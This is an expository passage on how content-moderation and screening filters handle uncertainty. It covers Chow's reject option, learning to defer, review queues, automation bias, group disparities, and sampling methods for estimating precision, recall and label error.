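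Time pressure probably makes reviews worse, though the evidence from NeurIPS is slight. In 2014, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter and more generous than the others. Late reviewers also rated their confidence lower, so they seem to have known that these reviews were not their best work.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can still be wrong, as they would be if two committees both chose papers by the number of references. Among accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later. Scores did correlate with citations among the rejected papers they could trace, so reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

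### Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people

If people are this inconsistent, a filter could plausibly do better, and Meta says its new one does. In July 2026 a spokesman said the company's new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts*). He was replying to complaints about wrongful bans, and said older tools had made the five bans in question. In November Meta gave the same two figures as the result of its "latest tests". By then, employees had told *The Guardian* that the AI often removed posts it shouldn't and struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

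Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the system only when it consistently does better than existing methods. For posts soliciting sex, the AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If that result is part of the 13% average, the AI's advantage must be smaller than 13% in some other areas, and it may do worse than people in some. Meta has not published a breakdown by language or by rule.

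Meta has not published the error rates either. 13% fewer mistakes could mean a drop from 5,000 to 4,350 per 100,000 posts, or from 500 to 435. "10% more violations" could mean that the share of violations caught rose from 50% to 55%, or from 90% to 99%. Meta also doesn't say how many posts it tested, how it chose them or how long the reviewers had for each one. "Mistakes" may cover only wrongful removals, or also posts that should have been removed but weren't. If it covers both, the two headline figures partly count the same improvement.

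For Meta to count experienced reviewers as mistaken, someone must also have decided the right answers, but the company doesn't say who. According to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained this way can still beat individual reviewers, because one person's lapses tend to cancel out over many examples, but it also learns the errors that most reviewers share. If the people who set the right answers made the same errors, the test would miss them.

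Meta's claim could well be true, but it is about average verdicts. Meta doesn't say whether either side could mark a post as doubtful, or how the test would have counted such a post.

### What the form allows

Many paid moderators have only seconds for each post and two buttons, one to leave it up and one to take it down. A moderator presses the same button whether guessing or certain, so the decision reveals no more about doubt than a filter's yes or no. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines comes from which buttons the moderators are given, and studies of screening show what happens when those options change.

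Figalová and colleagues gave people and language models the same instructions and the same answers to choose from, including "unclear". The review lead screened 1,131 records, four trained assistants divided the same records between them, and the models screened them all. The lead and the assistants agreed on whether to keep a record 72.8% of the time. GPT-5.4, given the records in files of about 100, agreed with the lead on 71.2% and with the assistants on 74.0%. Both human screens and both of GPT-5.4's runs in this format kept between 82% and 83% of the records that later proved relevant. These figures probably overstate recall, because nobody checked the records that every first-round screen had rejected. Gemini 3 agreed with the human screens on only about 55% of records.

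Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, made their models answer only "include" or "exclude". Across six reviews of software-engineering research, the models rejected ten papers that people had kept because the abstract left out something important. One abstract did not mention expert judgement, the topic of the review. The human screeners kept the paper in case the full text did, but the model excluded it. In another study, the researchers asked for probabilities instead. The models rarely answered 0.5 but fairly often gave 0.3 or 0.7, so they could express some doubt when the answer format allowed it. The two studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

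Some teams now include an option to express doubt in the model's instructions. *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management* used a model that answered "include", "uncertain" or "exclude", and people assessed everything in the first two groups. They also checked every exclusion, in case the model, like the one Yadav tested, gave confident answers where people would disagree.

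People and models still differ in what they do after expressing doubt. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, had the small model gpt-5.4-mini screen papers from eight reviews of drug research. On 22.2% of records it hedged or reported less than high confidence. The system then showed it a second program's assessment and asked it to reconsider, but it changed none of its decisions. Giving the model the same assessment from the start slightly improved the results. The researchers conclude that current models cannot resolve their own doubtful cases, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model. Its hedges might still have been useful for choosing which records a person should read.

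People sometimes change their minds. In the reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues studied, the human screeners reversed four wrong rejections after reading a model's reasons for including the papers. The NeurIPS chairs were more reluctant to change their decisions, but they had already discussed and announced them.

Two runs of the same model may agree more often than two people do. When Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions, the two runs matched on 91.7% of records, compared with 72.8% for the two human screens. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody asked the same person to screen the records twice. The two runs still disagreed on 94 records, and 29 of those were relevant studies that only one run had kept. The runs had almost the same overall recall, so only comparing their individual decisions could have revealed this.

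## Sending doubtful cases to people

A filter can pass doubtful items to a human reviewer instead of accepting or rejecting them itself. Moderators call this escalation. Researchers call it the "reject option", which is confusing here because the reviewer may well accept the item.

### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule, which is to take whichever of the three actions has the lowest expected cost. His papers of 1957 and 1970 are probably the earliest on the subject, according to *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021). Suppose, as before, that a wrongful rejection costs 4 and a miss costs 1. Suppose also that a human review costs 0.4 and is always right. If an item has probability *p* of breaking the rules, the expected cost is *p* for accepting it, 4 × (1 − *p*) for rejecting it, and 0.4 for escalating it. The filter should therefore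 accept the item if *p* is below 0.4, escalate it if *p* is from 0.4 to 0.9, and reject it if *p* is above 0.9.

In general, with C_r for the cost of a review, the filter should escalate when

C_r / C_fn ≤ p ≤ 1 − C_r / C_fp.

The posts with scores of 0.79 and 0.81, which the yes-or-no filter treated in opposite ways, now both go to a person. Each review saves a little under 0.4 compared with the better automatic decision. The saving is largest at the old threshold of 0.8 and falls to zero at 0.4 and 0.9. If a review cost more than 0.8, it would never be worthwhile, and the filter would again have only two outputs. The general formula for this limit is C_fp × C_fn / (C_fp + C_fn).

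When both kinds of error are equally bad, the band is symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review counted as 0.2 times as bad as an error, so a person reviews every item with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. It also points out that the exact probability doesn't matter outside the band, because items at 0.88 and 0.96 get the same treatment. A filter could therefore support escalation by passing on "accept", "reject" or "unsure" without the score, though whoever set the two thresholds would have decided for everyone else how to weigh errors against reviews.

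Escalation looks better than it is if we assume reviewers are always right. If they get 10% of both kinds of item wrong, escalating costs 0.4 + 0.4 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p*, and the band shrinks to between 0.62 and 0.86. At 20%, the band is only 0.75 to 0.82. The reviewers in the previous section often disagreed, so an operator who treats them as infallible will probably escalate too much.

Chow's rule also needs calibrated probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact ones in practice and describes an alternative in which testers search for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost on labelled examples. It cites studies in which this method worked better than Chow's rule on real data.

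### How much a filter can decide alone

Coverage is the share of items that a filter decides without a person. Selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. To plot a risk-coverage curve, testers sort a filter's verdicts from most to least confident, then calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If confidence is a useful guide, the curve starts low and rises towards the filter's overall error rate at full coverage.

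The area under this curve summarises it in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as

AURC = (1/N) × Σ R_i,

where R_i is the error rate among the *i* most confident verdicts and N is the total number. Take a filter that gives five verdicts and gets two wrong. If the two mistakes are the verdicts it was least sure of, the AURC is 0.13. If they are the two it was surest of, the AURC is 0.71. Accuracy is 60% either way, so a test that recorded only the verdicts would rate the two filters the same.

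Mazzoni and Failla found almost as sharp a contrast between Jev and Laya, the two "System One" models in their October 2026 benchmark. In one test, the models had to say which rule, if any, a Reddit comment broke. In its best set-up, Jev was right 69.5% of the time. Its confidence was 0.8 or more on 48.7% of comments, and it was right on 84.5% of those. It was therefore right on only about 55% of the remaining comments, which contained about three-quarters of its mistakes. Sending these to people would catch most of the errors, but people would have to read about half the comments, and about one in six of the automatic decisions would still be wrong. Jev did better at sorting Bluesky posts into safe and unsafe, where its confidence was 0.8 or more on 71.9% of posts.

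Laya's confidence barely helped to separate correct decisions from incorrect ones on the Reddit comments. The chance that a correct decision had higher confidence than an incorrect one ranged from 0.49 to 0.60 across set-ups, and guessing would give 0.5. On Bluesky posts, its confident decisions were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 66.0% for all its decisions, so an operator who sent the uncertain posts to people would have automated the less accurate decisions.

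### Learning when to defer

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the filter to judge it correctly. Suppose a filter has a 70% chance of being right about each of two posts. The first is a sarcastic remark of a kind that reviewers judge correctly 95% of the time, so escalating it helps. The second is in a dialect that none of the reviewers speaks, and they judge such posts correctly only 60% of the time, so escalating it makes a mistake more likely.

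In a family of methods called learning to defer, engineers train a system on past items for which they have both the reviewer's verdict and the right answer. The system learns which items to decide itself and which to hand over to a reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to papers from 2018 and 2020. The approach works only if people and machines make different mistakes and something in the data shows where. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) draws this condition from earlier research.

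Even a simple division of labour between people and AI can help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines the checking of factual claims made by AI models. Combining AI and human ratings according to the AI rater's confidence gave better results than relying on either alone.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied a related idea to content moderation. Their system learns when a language model is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't model the reviewers. They tested nine language models on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Each model answered with one of four digits, which stood for "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". The last meant that the written policy did not settle the case. A second, much simpler model then estimated whether the answer was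 right, using the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and whether the answer was one of the two inconclusive ones. The study counted items with a low estimate as sent to review, but no reviewers took part, and the cost calculation treated every escalated item as correctly resolved.

On the texts, the method did much better than escalating by token probabilities alone. For gpt-4o-mini, escalations fell from 331 to 148 out of about 900 decisions, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38. On the videos, the cost for gpt-4o-mini fell from $37 to $22, but the method saved only $2 with gpt-4.1-mini and nothing with the three open models.

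Counting both reviews and missed errors, the new method would cost an operator roughly $120, not the reported $38. Trusting gpt-4o-mini on everything cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error. The researchers priced a review at about 0.64 of an error, or $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The reported figure is lower because the formula charges for each missed error and also subtracts the value of each error caught. The best of the simpler methods would cost over $200 on the same basis as the $120, so the new method is clearly better at choosing what to escalate. But it saves very little compared with never escalating, because reviews are expensive relative to errors. Under Chow's rule, when both kinds of error cost 1, a review is worth buying only if it costs less than 0.5, and here it costs about 0.64.

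The two inconclusive answers, "too little evidence" and "not covered by the policy", may be the most practical part of the design. Bachar and colleagues propose sending posts of the first kind to senior reviewers and using posts of the second kind to prompt a change in the policy or further training. An operator couldn't work out which of these a post needs from a confidence score of 0.6.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

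Suppose a platform escalates 2% of a million daily posts and each review takes two minutes. The 20,000 reviews would take about 667 hours a day. If each reviewer can manage six hours of careful reading a day, the platform needs about 111 reviewers at work every day. If it escalated half its posts, the same share of Reddit comments that Jev was unsure about, the reviews would take about 17,000 hours a day.

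An operator with too few reviewers can raise the review cost in Chow's formula until its reviewers can handle all the escalated posts. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 narrows the band in the worked example to between 0.6 and 0.85. The posts nearest 0.8 on each side still go to a person.

The right setting changes with the length of the queue, and Saketos and colleagues worked out how. In their model, every item in the queue adds a cost *h* for each time step it waits. If *b* items are already waiting and reviewers finish one item per step with probability μ, their formula for clearing the queue implies that one more item adds a waiting cost of

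*h* × (*b* + 1) / μ,

provided that nothing else joins. Let *h* be 0.01 and μ be 0.5. With nine items waiting, another adds 0.2, which brings the full cost of a review to 0.6. With 19 waiting, it adds 0.4, the full cost reaches 0.8, and escalation stops being worthwhile. A post scored 0.55 would then go to a reviewer when the queue was empty, but straight onto the site when it was long. Someone who later looked up the verdict could not tell that the queue had decided it.

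Escalation also determines what the system can learn, because nobody checks the items it handles alone. If a few lucky results make it overestimate its accuracy on one kind of post, it stops escalating those posts and gets no reviews that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that keeps its estimate of the model's accuracy low until reviewers have checked enough cases. They tested it on maths problems and medical exam questions, and assumed that experts always answer correctly. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) had already modelled, for social media posts, the same combination of delayed reviews and feedback limited to escalated items.

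Long queues can make reviewers less accurate too. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this effect in the decision to escalate by tracking how much work a person has already done and setting upper and lower limits on their workload.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that human review can never keep pace with automation, since a company with enough reviewers to judge every case properly would not need the filter. That is a fair criticism of promises that a person checks everything, but escalation is meant to cover only a small share of cases. It is harder to answer Clyde's other objection, that reviewers see only the posts the software selects and so cannot correct the mistakes it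 makes with high confidence.

### What to show the reviewer

Once a post is in the queue, the operator has to decide whether the reviewer should see the filter's verdict and score. Showing them risks automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its label, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and evidence it had gathered, their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

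*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) instead found, in an online fact-checking experiment, that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. These findings are compatible, since someone can stop looking carefully and still trust their first impression too much.

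Professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both partly reflected the same evidence. A moderator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a moderator sees a slur in a post and puts the odds that the post breaks the rules at 4 to 1, and the filter gives the same odds because of the same word. Treating these as two separate opinions gives odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, when the evidence supports only 80%.

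In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work. This suggests that the score is more useful for deciding which cases people review, and in what order, than for advising the reviewer. An operator worried about automation bias could show the post, its context and the relevant rule first, and reveal the score after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The operator would lose little and get a second opinion that the filter had not influenced.

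### Who gets a second look

Escalation can raise a filter's average accuracy on the cases it still decides, while accuracy for some groups improves less or even falls. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. In all five, accuracy on the remaining items rose as the models abstained more often, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, when the models answered only the half of the items they were surest of, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On a task about hair colour in photos, accuracy for the worst-served group fell because, for that group, the models were most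 confident when they were wrong.

When a filter is wrong with high confidence, it has usually learned a shortcut that works for most people. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need treatment. A moderation filter that has learned to associate a word with abuse could be just as confidently wrong about people who use the word among friends.

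A group can therefore lose out either because the filter often has low confidence on its members' posts, which then wait for review, or because the filter makes high-confidence errors on them that are never reviewed. Jones and colleagues narrowed the gaps by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, but this requires knowing people's groups during training. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* gives operators a way to set a separate escalation rate for each group.

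Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that treating groups differently in this way could itself be direct discrimination under UK law. They propose "selective friction" instead, which always shows the prediction to the person deciding. When the model's confidence is low, it adds a warning with the confidence figure to slow them down. Ordinary abstention would hide the prediction in those cases.

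Sargeant and colleagues' case is partly legal. Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral-looking rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They think a confidence threshold for abstention would probably fail that test, partly because friction is a less discriminatory alternative. They accept that friction could also be unlawful, depending on how an organisation uses it.

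The practical case is weaker. They analysed hypothetical loan and moderation decisions but did not run an experiment, and they acknowledge that people often misread confidence figures, particularly under time pressure. Jain and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that displaying confidence will make people more careful. Friction also depends on a person deciding every case, which may be realistic for loans but not for a million posts a day. It doesn't prevent mistakes the model makes with high confidence, because they trigger no warning. Their recommendation to log the confidence score, whether it triggered an intervention, and whether the person agreed with the model would be useful under either system.

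### Milder actions than refusal

An operator can also take a milder action in doubtful cases. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), platforms such as YouTube and Spotify sort comments into categories, including public, held for review and likely spam, and leave ambiguous comments to human moderators. Other platforms put a warning label on a post or show it to fewer people.

Warning labels can replace much of the reviewers' work. Suppose that labelling an acceptable post carries a loss of 0.5, compared with 4 for removing it, and that labelling a violating post carries a loss of 0.3, because some people still read it. If the other losses stay the same, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to accept a post when the probability of a violation is below 0.4, ask a reviewer from 0.4 to 0.5, add a label from 0.5 to about 0.92, and remove the post above that. Most of the posts that would have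 gone to a reviewer now get a label within moments. These values are invented, but the review queue will shrink whenever a label does little harm to acceptable posts and prevents much of the harm from violating ones.

Some mild actions are harder to notice than a removal. Sargeant and colleagues describe "shadowbanning", in which a platform hides posts or makes them less visible, and cite complaints that it disproportionately affects queer users, people of colour and people who don't write in English. Users who don't know that a platform has restricted their post have no reason to appeal.

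AI companies can give a weaker answer instead of none, as Anthropic does when a flagged request to Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model. A student whose harmless biology question is flagged still gets help, though perhaps not as good, and nobody has to wait for a reviewer. But a milder action gives the operator a reason to flag more. If a wrongful flag goes from being four times as harmful as a miss to equally harmful, the best yes-or-no threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and the filter will flag many acceptable requests it previously let through.

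## Measuring error rates when only the verdict is visible

A filter's decision records can't show how often it was wrong. To find out, someone has to judge the items again. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* makes this point about Meta's public reports, which count removals but leave their precision unknown. Nobody can recheck a million posts a day, so testers relabel a sample.

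### Sampling rejected and accepted items

Precision is fairly easy to estimate. In the earlier example of a million posts a day, the filter rejects 18,900 posts, 9,000 of them correctly. A tester who relabels 1,000 random rejections will find about 476 that break the rules. The 95% confidence interval for precision then runs from about 45% to 51%, which is narrow enough for most purposes.

Recall is much harder to measure, because the tester has to find violating posts that the filter accepted. The filter's true recall is 90%, and 1,000 of the 981,100 posts it accepts are violating, so a random sample of 1,000 accepted posts contains about one miss on average. More than a third of such samples contain no misses, which would lead the tester to estimate recall at 100%. About one in twelve contain three or more, for an estimate of 75% or less.

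Bluesky publishes the warning labels its moderation service puts on posts, so outsiders can check them. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 unsafe ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six. That is a recall of 22%, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 11% to 41%, because the sample had only 27 unsafe posts.

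The researchers also judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, taking equal numbers from nine categories, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Equal sampling understates the service's overall precision, which is about 95% when each category is weighted by its share of labels. Pornography accounts for about 71% of Bluesky's labels in these categories, and the researchers agreed with all 111 they checked. "Rude" accounts for about 2%, and they agreed with only 51% of those they checked, partly because they read replies without the rest of the conversation.

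### Using scores to find the misses

A tester who has the scores can look where misses are likely. Suppose 80% of the misses are among the 2% of accepted posts with the highest scores. A sample of 1,000 posts from that 2% would contain about 41 misses instead of one.

On its own, that sample gives no information about the other 98% of accepted posts. The tester therefore samples both parts and counts each miss as the number of posts it stands for:

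estimated misses = Σ 1/π_i,

where the sum covers the misses found and π_i is the chance that post *i* had of entering the sample. With 500 labels in each part, a miss from the top slice stands for about 39 posts and a miss from the rest stands for about 1,923. Most samples contain about 20 misses from the top slice and none from the rest, giving an estimate near 800. About one sample in ten also includes a miss from the rest, and the estimate jumps to about 2,700. The average over many samples is 1,000, the true number. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, though any single one may be well off.

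The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 labels. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated number of misses.

| Labels from the top 2% | Labels from the other 98% | Misses found, on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 1 | 990 |
| 220 | 780 | 9 | 560 |
| 500 | 500 | 20 | 640 |

A tester who sees only verdicts has to sample at random, which gives roughly the 20/980 split. That tester would need about 3,100 labels to match the accuracy of the 220/780 split. The even split finds more misses than 220/780 but gives a worse estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rare misses with low scores. Using all 1,000 labels on the top slice would give an estimate of about 800, which is fairly close, but the tester couldn't know whether the rest contained 200 misses or 5,000.

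*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested random and score-based sampling 1,000 times each on a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from interviews with firms. The recall estimates averaged 0.95 with both methods, but their spread was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with score-based sampling.

Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to violating posts. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts a chance (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). In three policy areas, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as same-sized samples chosen by views alone.

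The score affects only which posts Pinterest labels, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence intervals widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the intervals. They became 2.9 times as wide when the researchers used the score's fourth power instead of the score, because a violation with a low score then represented a very large number of posts.

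*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tests a method that divides items into groups and favours likely errors within each group. For a classifier that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, random sampling had nine times the mean squared error of this method when each used 100 labels. The benefit was much smaller on other data. On breast-cancer cases, favouring likely errors beat random sampling only when the cases were also divided into groups.

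Even sampling based on scores can't guarantee that reviewers will find enough missed violations to estimate recall precisely. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for violations in records of AI agents at work. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their recall estimates remained imprecise.

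An outsider who can't see a filter's scores can use a substitute for them to choose which posts to review. Singh and colleagues took 336 image posts that Bluesky had labelled and searched 40 million posts for the most similar unlabelled one to each. They ran these matches through the commercial classifier that Bluesky uses and a public copy of Bluesky's rules, which may be out of date. The rules flagged 47. The researchers judged the other 289 by hand and found 36 unsafe posts that Bluesky had missed, about one in nine of the 336. This figure can't be used to calculate recall because they chose the closest matches instead of sampling with known probabilities.

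Of the 36 misses, 22 had a relevant score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold. The other 14 had high scores only for things the rules ignore. Lowering a threshold might catch some of the 22 but would not catch any of the 14. Bluesky's public record doesn't distinguish between the two groups, because it shows only that neither received a label.

### What a sample with no errors proves

If a tester finds no misses in 1,000 random accepted posts, up to about 0.3% of accepted posts could still be violating, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from the rule of three, by which the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence if *n* random items contain no errors. The rule works because, if a share *q* of accepted posts is violating, a random sample of *n* posts contains no misses with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *q* is 3/*n*.

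If a random sample of 1,000 accepted posts contains no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.3%. That allows for about 2,900 misses among the 981,100 accepted posts, so recall could be as low as 75%. To support a claim of 95% recall, the tester would need to check about 6,200 random accepted posts and find no misses. For very small samples, the exact formula is better than the shortcut. Singh and colleagues agreed with all six of Bluesky's labels in their random sample, but six correct labels are still compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

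Lawyers face the same problem when they search for evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands of emails, usually with search terms or a classifier. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the documents that the search discarded and count any relevant ones as misses.

*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case, shows how misleading a low elusion rate can be. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro, the court-appointed special master, estimated from this that about 530 of the 662,502 discarded documents were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. The search under test had produced just 54 documents, so even at the low end it had missed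 more than half of the relevant ones. The rate looked tiny because it compared the misses with all the discarded documents, nearly all of which were irrelevant email.

A new search term then turned up 28 more relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the test's reliability and ordered Deal Genius to check another 50 documents. But a random sample the size of the original would miss all 28 about nine times in ten, so their absence shows that the sample was too small, not that it was badly drawn.

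The sample size came from a convention. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, the sample size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to help much in measuring a rate of 0.08%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of recall. They also criticise lawyers for testing only one stage of a search. If keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, a classifier keeps 80% of those, and human readers recognise 75% of the ones it keeps, overall recall is 42%.

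ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents marked relevant as well as the discarded ones, because sampling only the discarded ones (an elusion sample) can overestimate recall. Courts don't necessarily require this. Berman's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026) describes a case in which the parties agreed to sample their discarded documents, but the judge refused to make the defendants recheck those marked relevant, reasoning that the rules don't forbid handing over too much. That reasoning doesn't apply to content moderation, where wrongly flagging a post harms its author.

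The other side in a lawsuit may not see the test results either. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) reports that a court declined to order LinkedIn to disclose elusion estimates for its AI document review.

### Correcting for mistakes in the labels

The calculations so far assume that whoever relabels the sample is always right. When the mistakes are predictable, testers can correct for them with a formula that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let θ be the true share of violating items and *p* the share that a labeller or filter marks as violating. Sensitivity, *se*, is the same as recall, and specificity, *sp*, is the share of acceptable items that it correctly leaves alone. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the marked items are a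 mixture of true and false detections:

*p* = *se* × θ + (1 − *sp*) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *sp* − 1) / (*se* + *sp* − 1).

The filter in the million-post example rejects 1.89% of posts, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The formula gives 0.0089 / 0.89, or 1%, which is the correct base rate. It uses the filter's verdicts rather than its scores, but it also needs accurate error rates. If the filter wrongly rejected 1.5% of acceptable posts instead of 1%, the same 1.89% rejection rate would imply a base rate of only 0.44%.

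Small errors in specificity matter this much because nearly all the posts are acceptable. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a violation accounts for 0.1% of views, so a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable material will roughly double the apparent number of violations. Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling, so it monitors this error closely and applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level of violations.

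*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction can also produce a negative estimate, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero. That study measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then assumed that the same rates applied to all 65,704 pairs.

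*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect and flagged nothing in one batch of an AI agent's conversations. No formula can recover the true defect rate from a count of zero, so people have to read some of the conversations.

The formula doesn't help if the labellers copy the filter's mistakes. Grossman and Cormack warn that when labellers know or can guess the earlier verdict, there is no limit to how wrong the estimate can be. A tester can largely avoid this by mixing accepted and rejected items and hiding the verdicts. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) describes a harder problem, which is that a platform's auditors often share the filter's rulebook, training and tools, so they may misread a policy in the same way. A confidence interval won't reveal these shared errors, because it accounts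 only for chance.

### Detecting change

Operators also need to notice when a filter starts behaving differently. They can watch either the average score or the share of items rejected. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the average shifts slightly, the share of the statistical information that survives in the verdicts is

φ(c)² / [Φ(c) × (1 − Φ(c))],

where *c* is the threshold in standard deviations from the mean, φ is the height of the normal curve at *c*, and Φ is the share of items below it. A threshold at the median keeps about 64% of the information. One that flags 1.9% of items, as in the million-post example, keeps about 11%, so the operator needs roughly nine times as many items to detect the same shift.

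The difference is greatest for small groups. If the average score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a language with 2,000 posts a day, the operator would probably notice within a day, because the rise is about 4.5 times the usual random variation in the daily average. Someone who sees only the verdicts would see daily rejections rise from about 38 to 48, when they already vary by about six either way.

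Kyomuhangi, Abeku and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference*, found the same pattern when they turned health measurements into yes-or-no results for disease maps. They lost the most information when nearly everyone, or nearly no one, counted as ill.

Medical researchers often accept this loss without making up for it. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes a comparison of 21,435 clinical trials. Trials with yes-or-no outcomes had more participants on average than trials with numerical outcomes, but gave less precise results. Some of those outcomes, such as death, are inherently yes or no, so some of the loss was unavoidable.

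A change in scores doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has changed. Scores may rise because more people are breaking the rules, because a harmless new slang word resembles an insult, or because the vendor has updated the model. After an update, the filter could also stop rejecting 500 spam posts and start rejecting 500 jokes, with almost no change in the rejection rate or average score. Pinterest labels the same posts again when its estimates move unexpectedly, and asks experts to check the posts that most influence the result.

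### Estimating accuracy without labels

If scores are well calibrated, an operator can use them to estimate precision and recall without relabelling anything, which is impossible with verdicts alone. If a filter rejects 100 posts scored 0.81 and 100 scored 0.99, the expected number of wrongful rejections is 19 + 1 = 20, so the estimated precision is 90%. Adding up the scores of the accepted posts gives the expected number of misses. The operator can then estimate recall by dividing the 180 expected correct rejections by the sum of those 180 and the expected misses.

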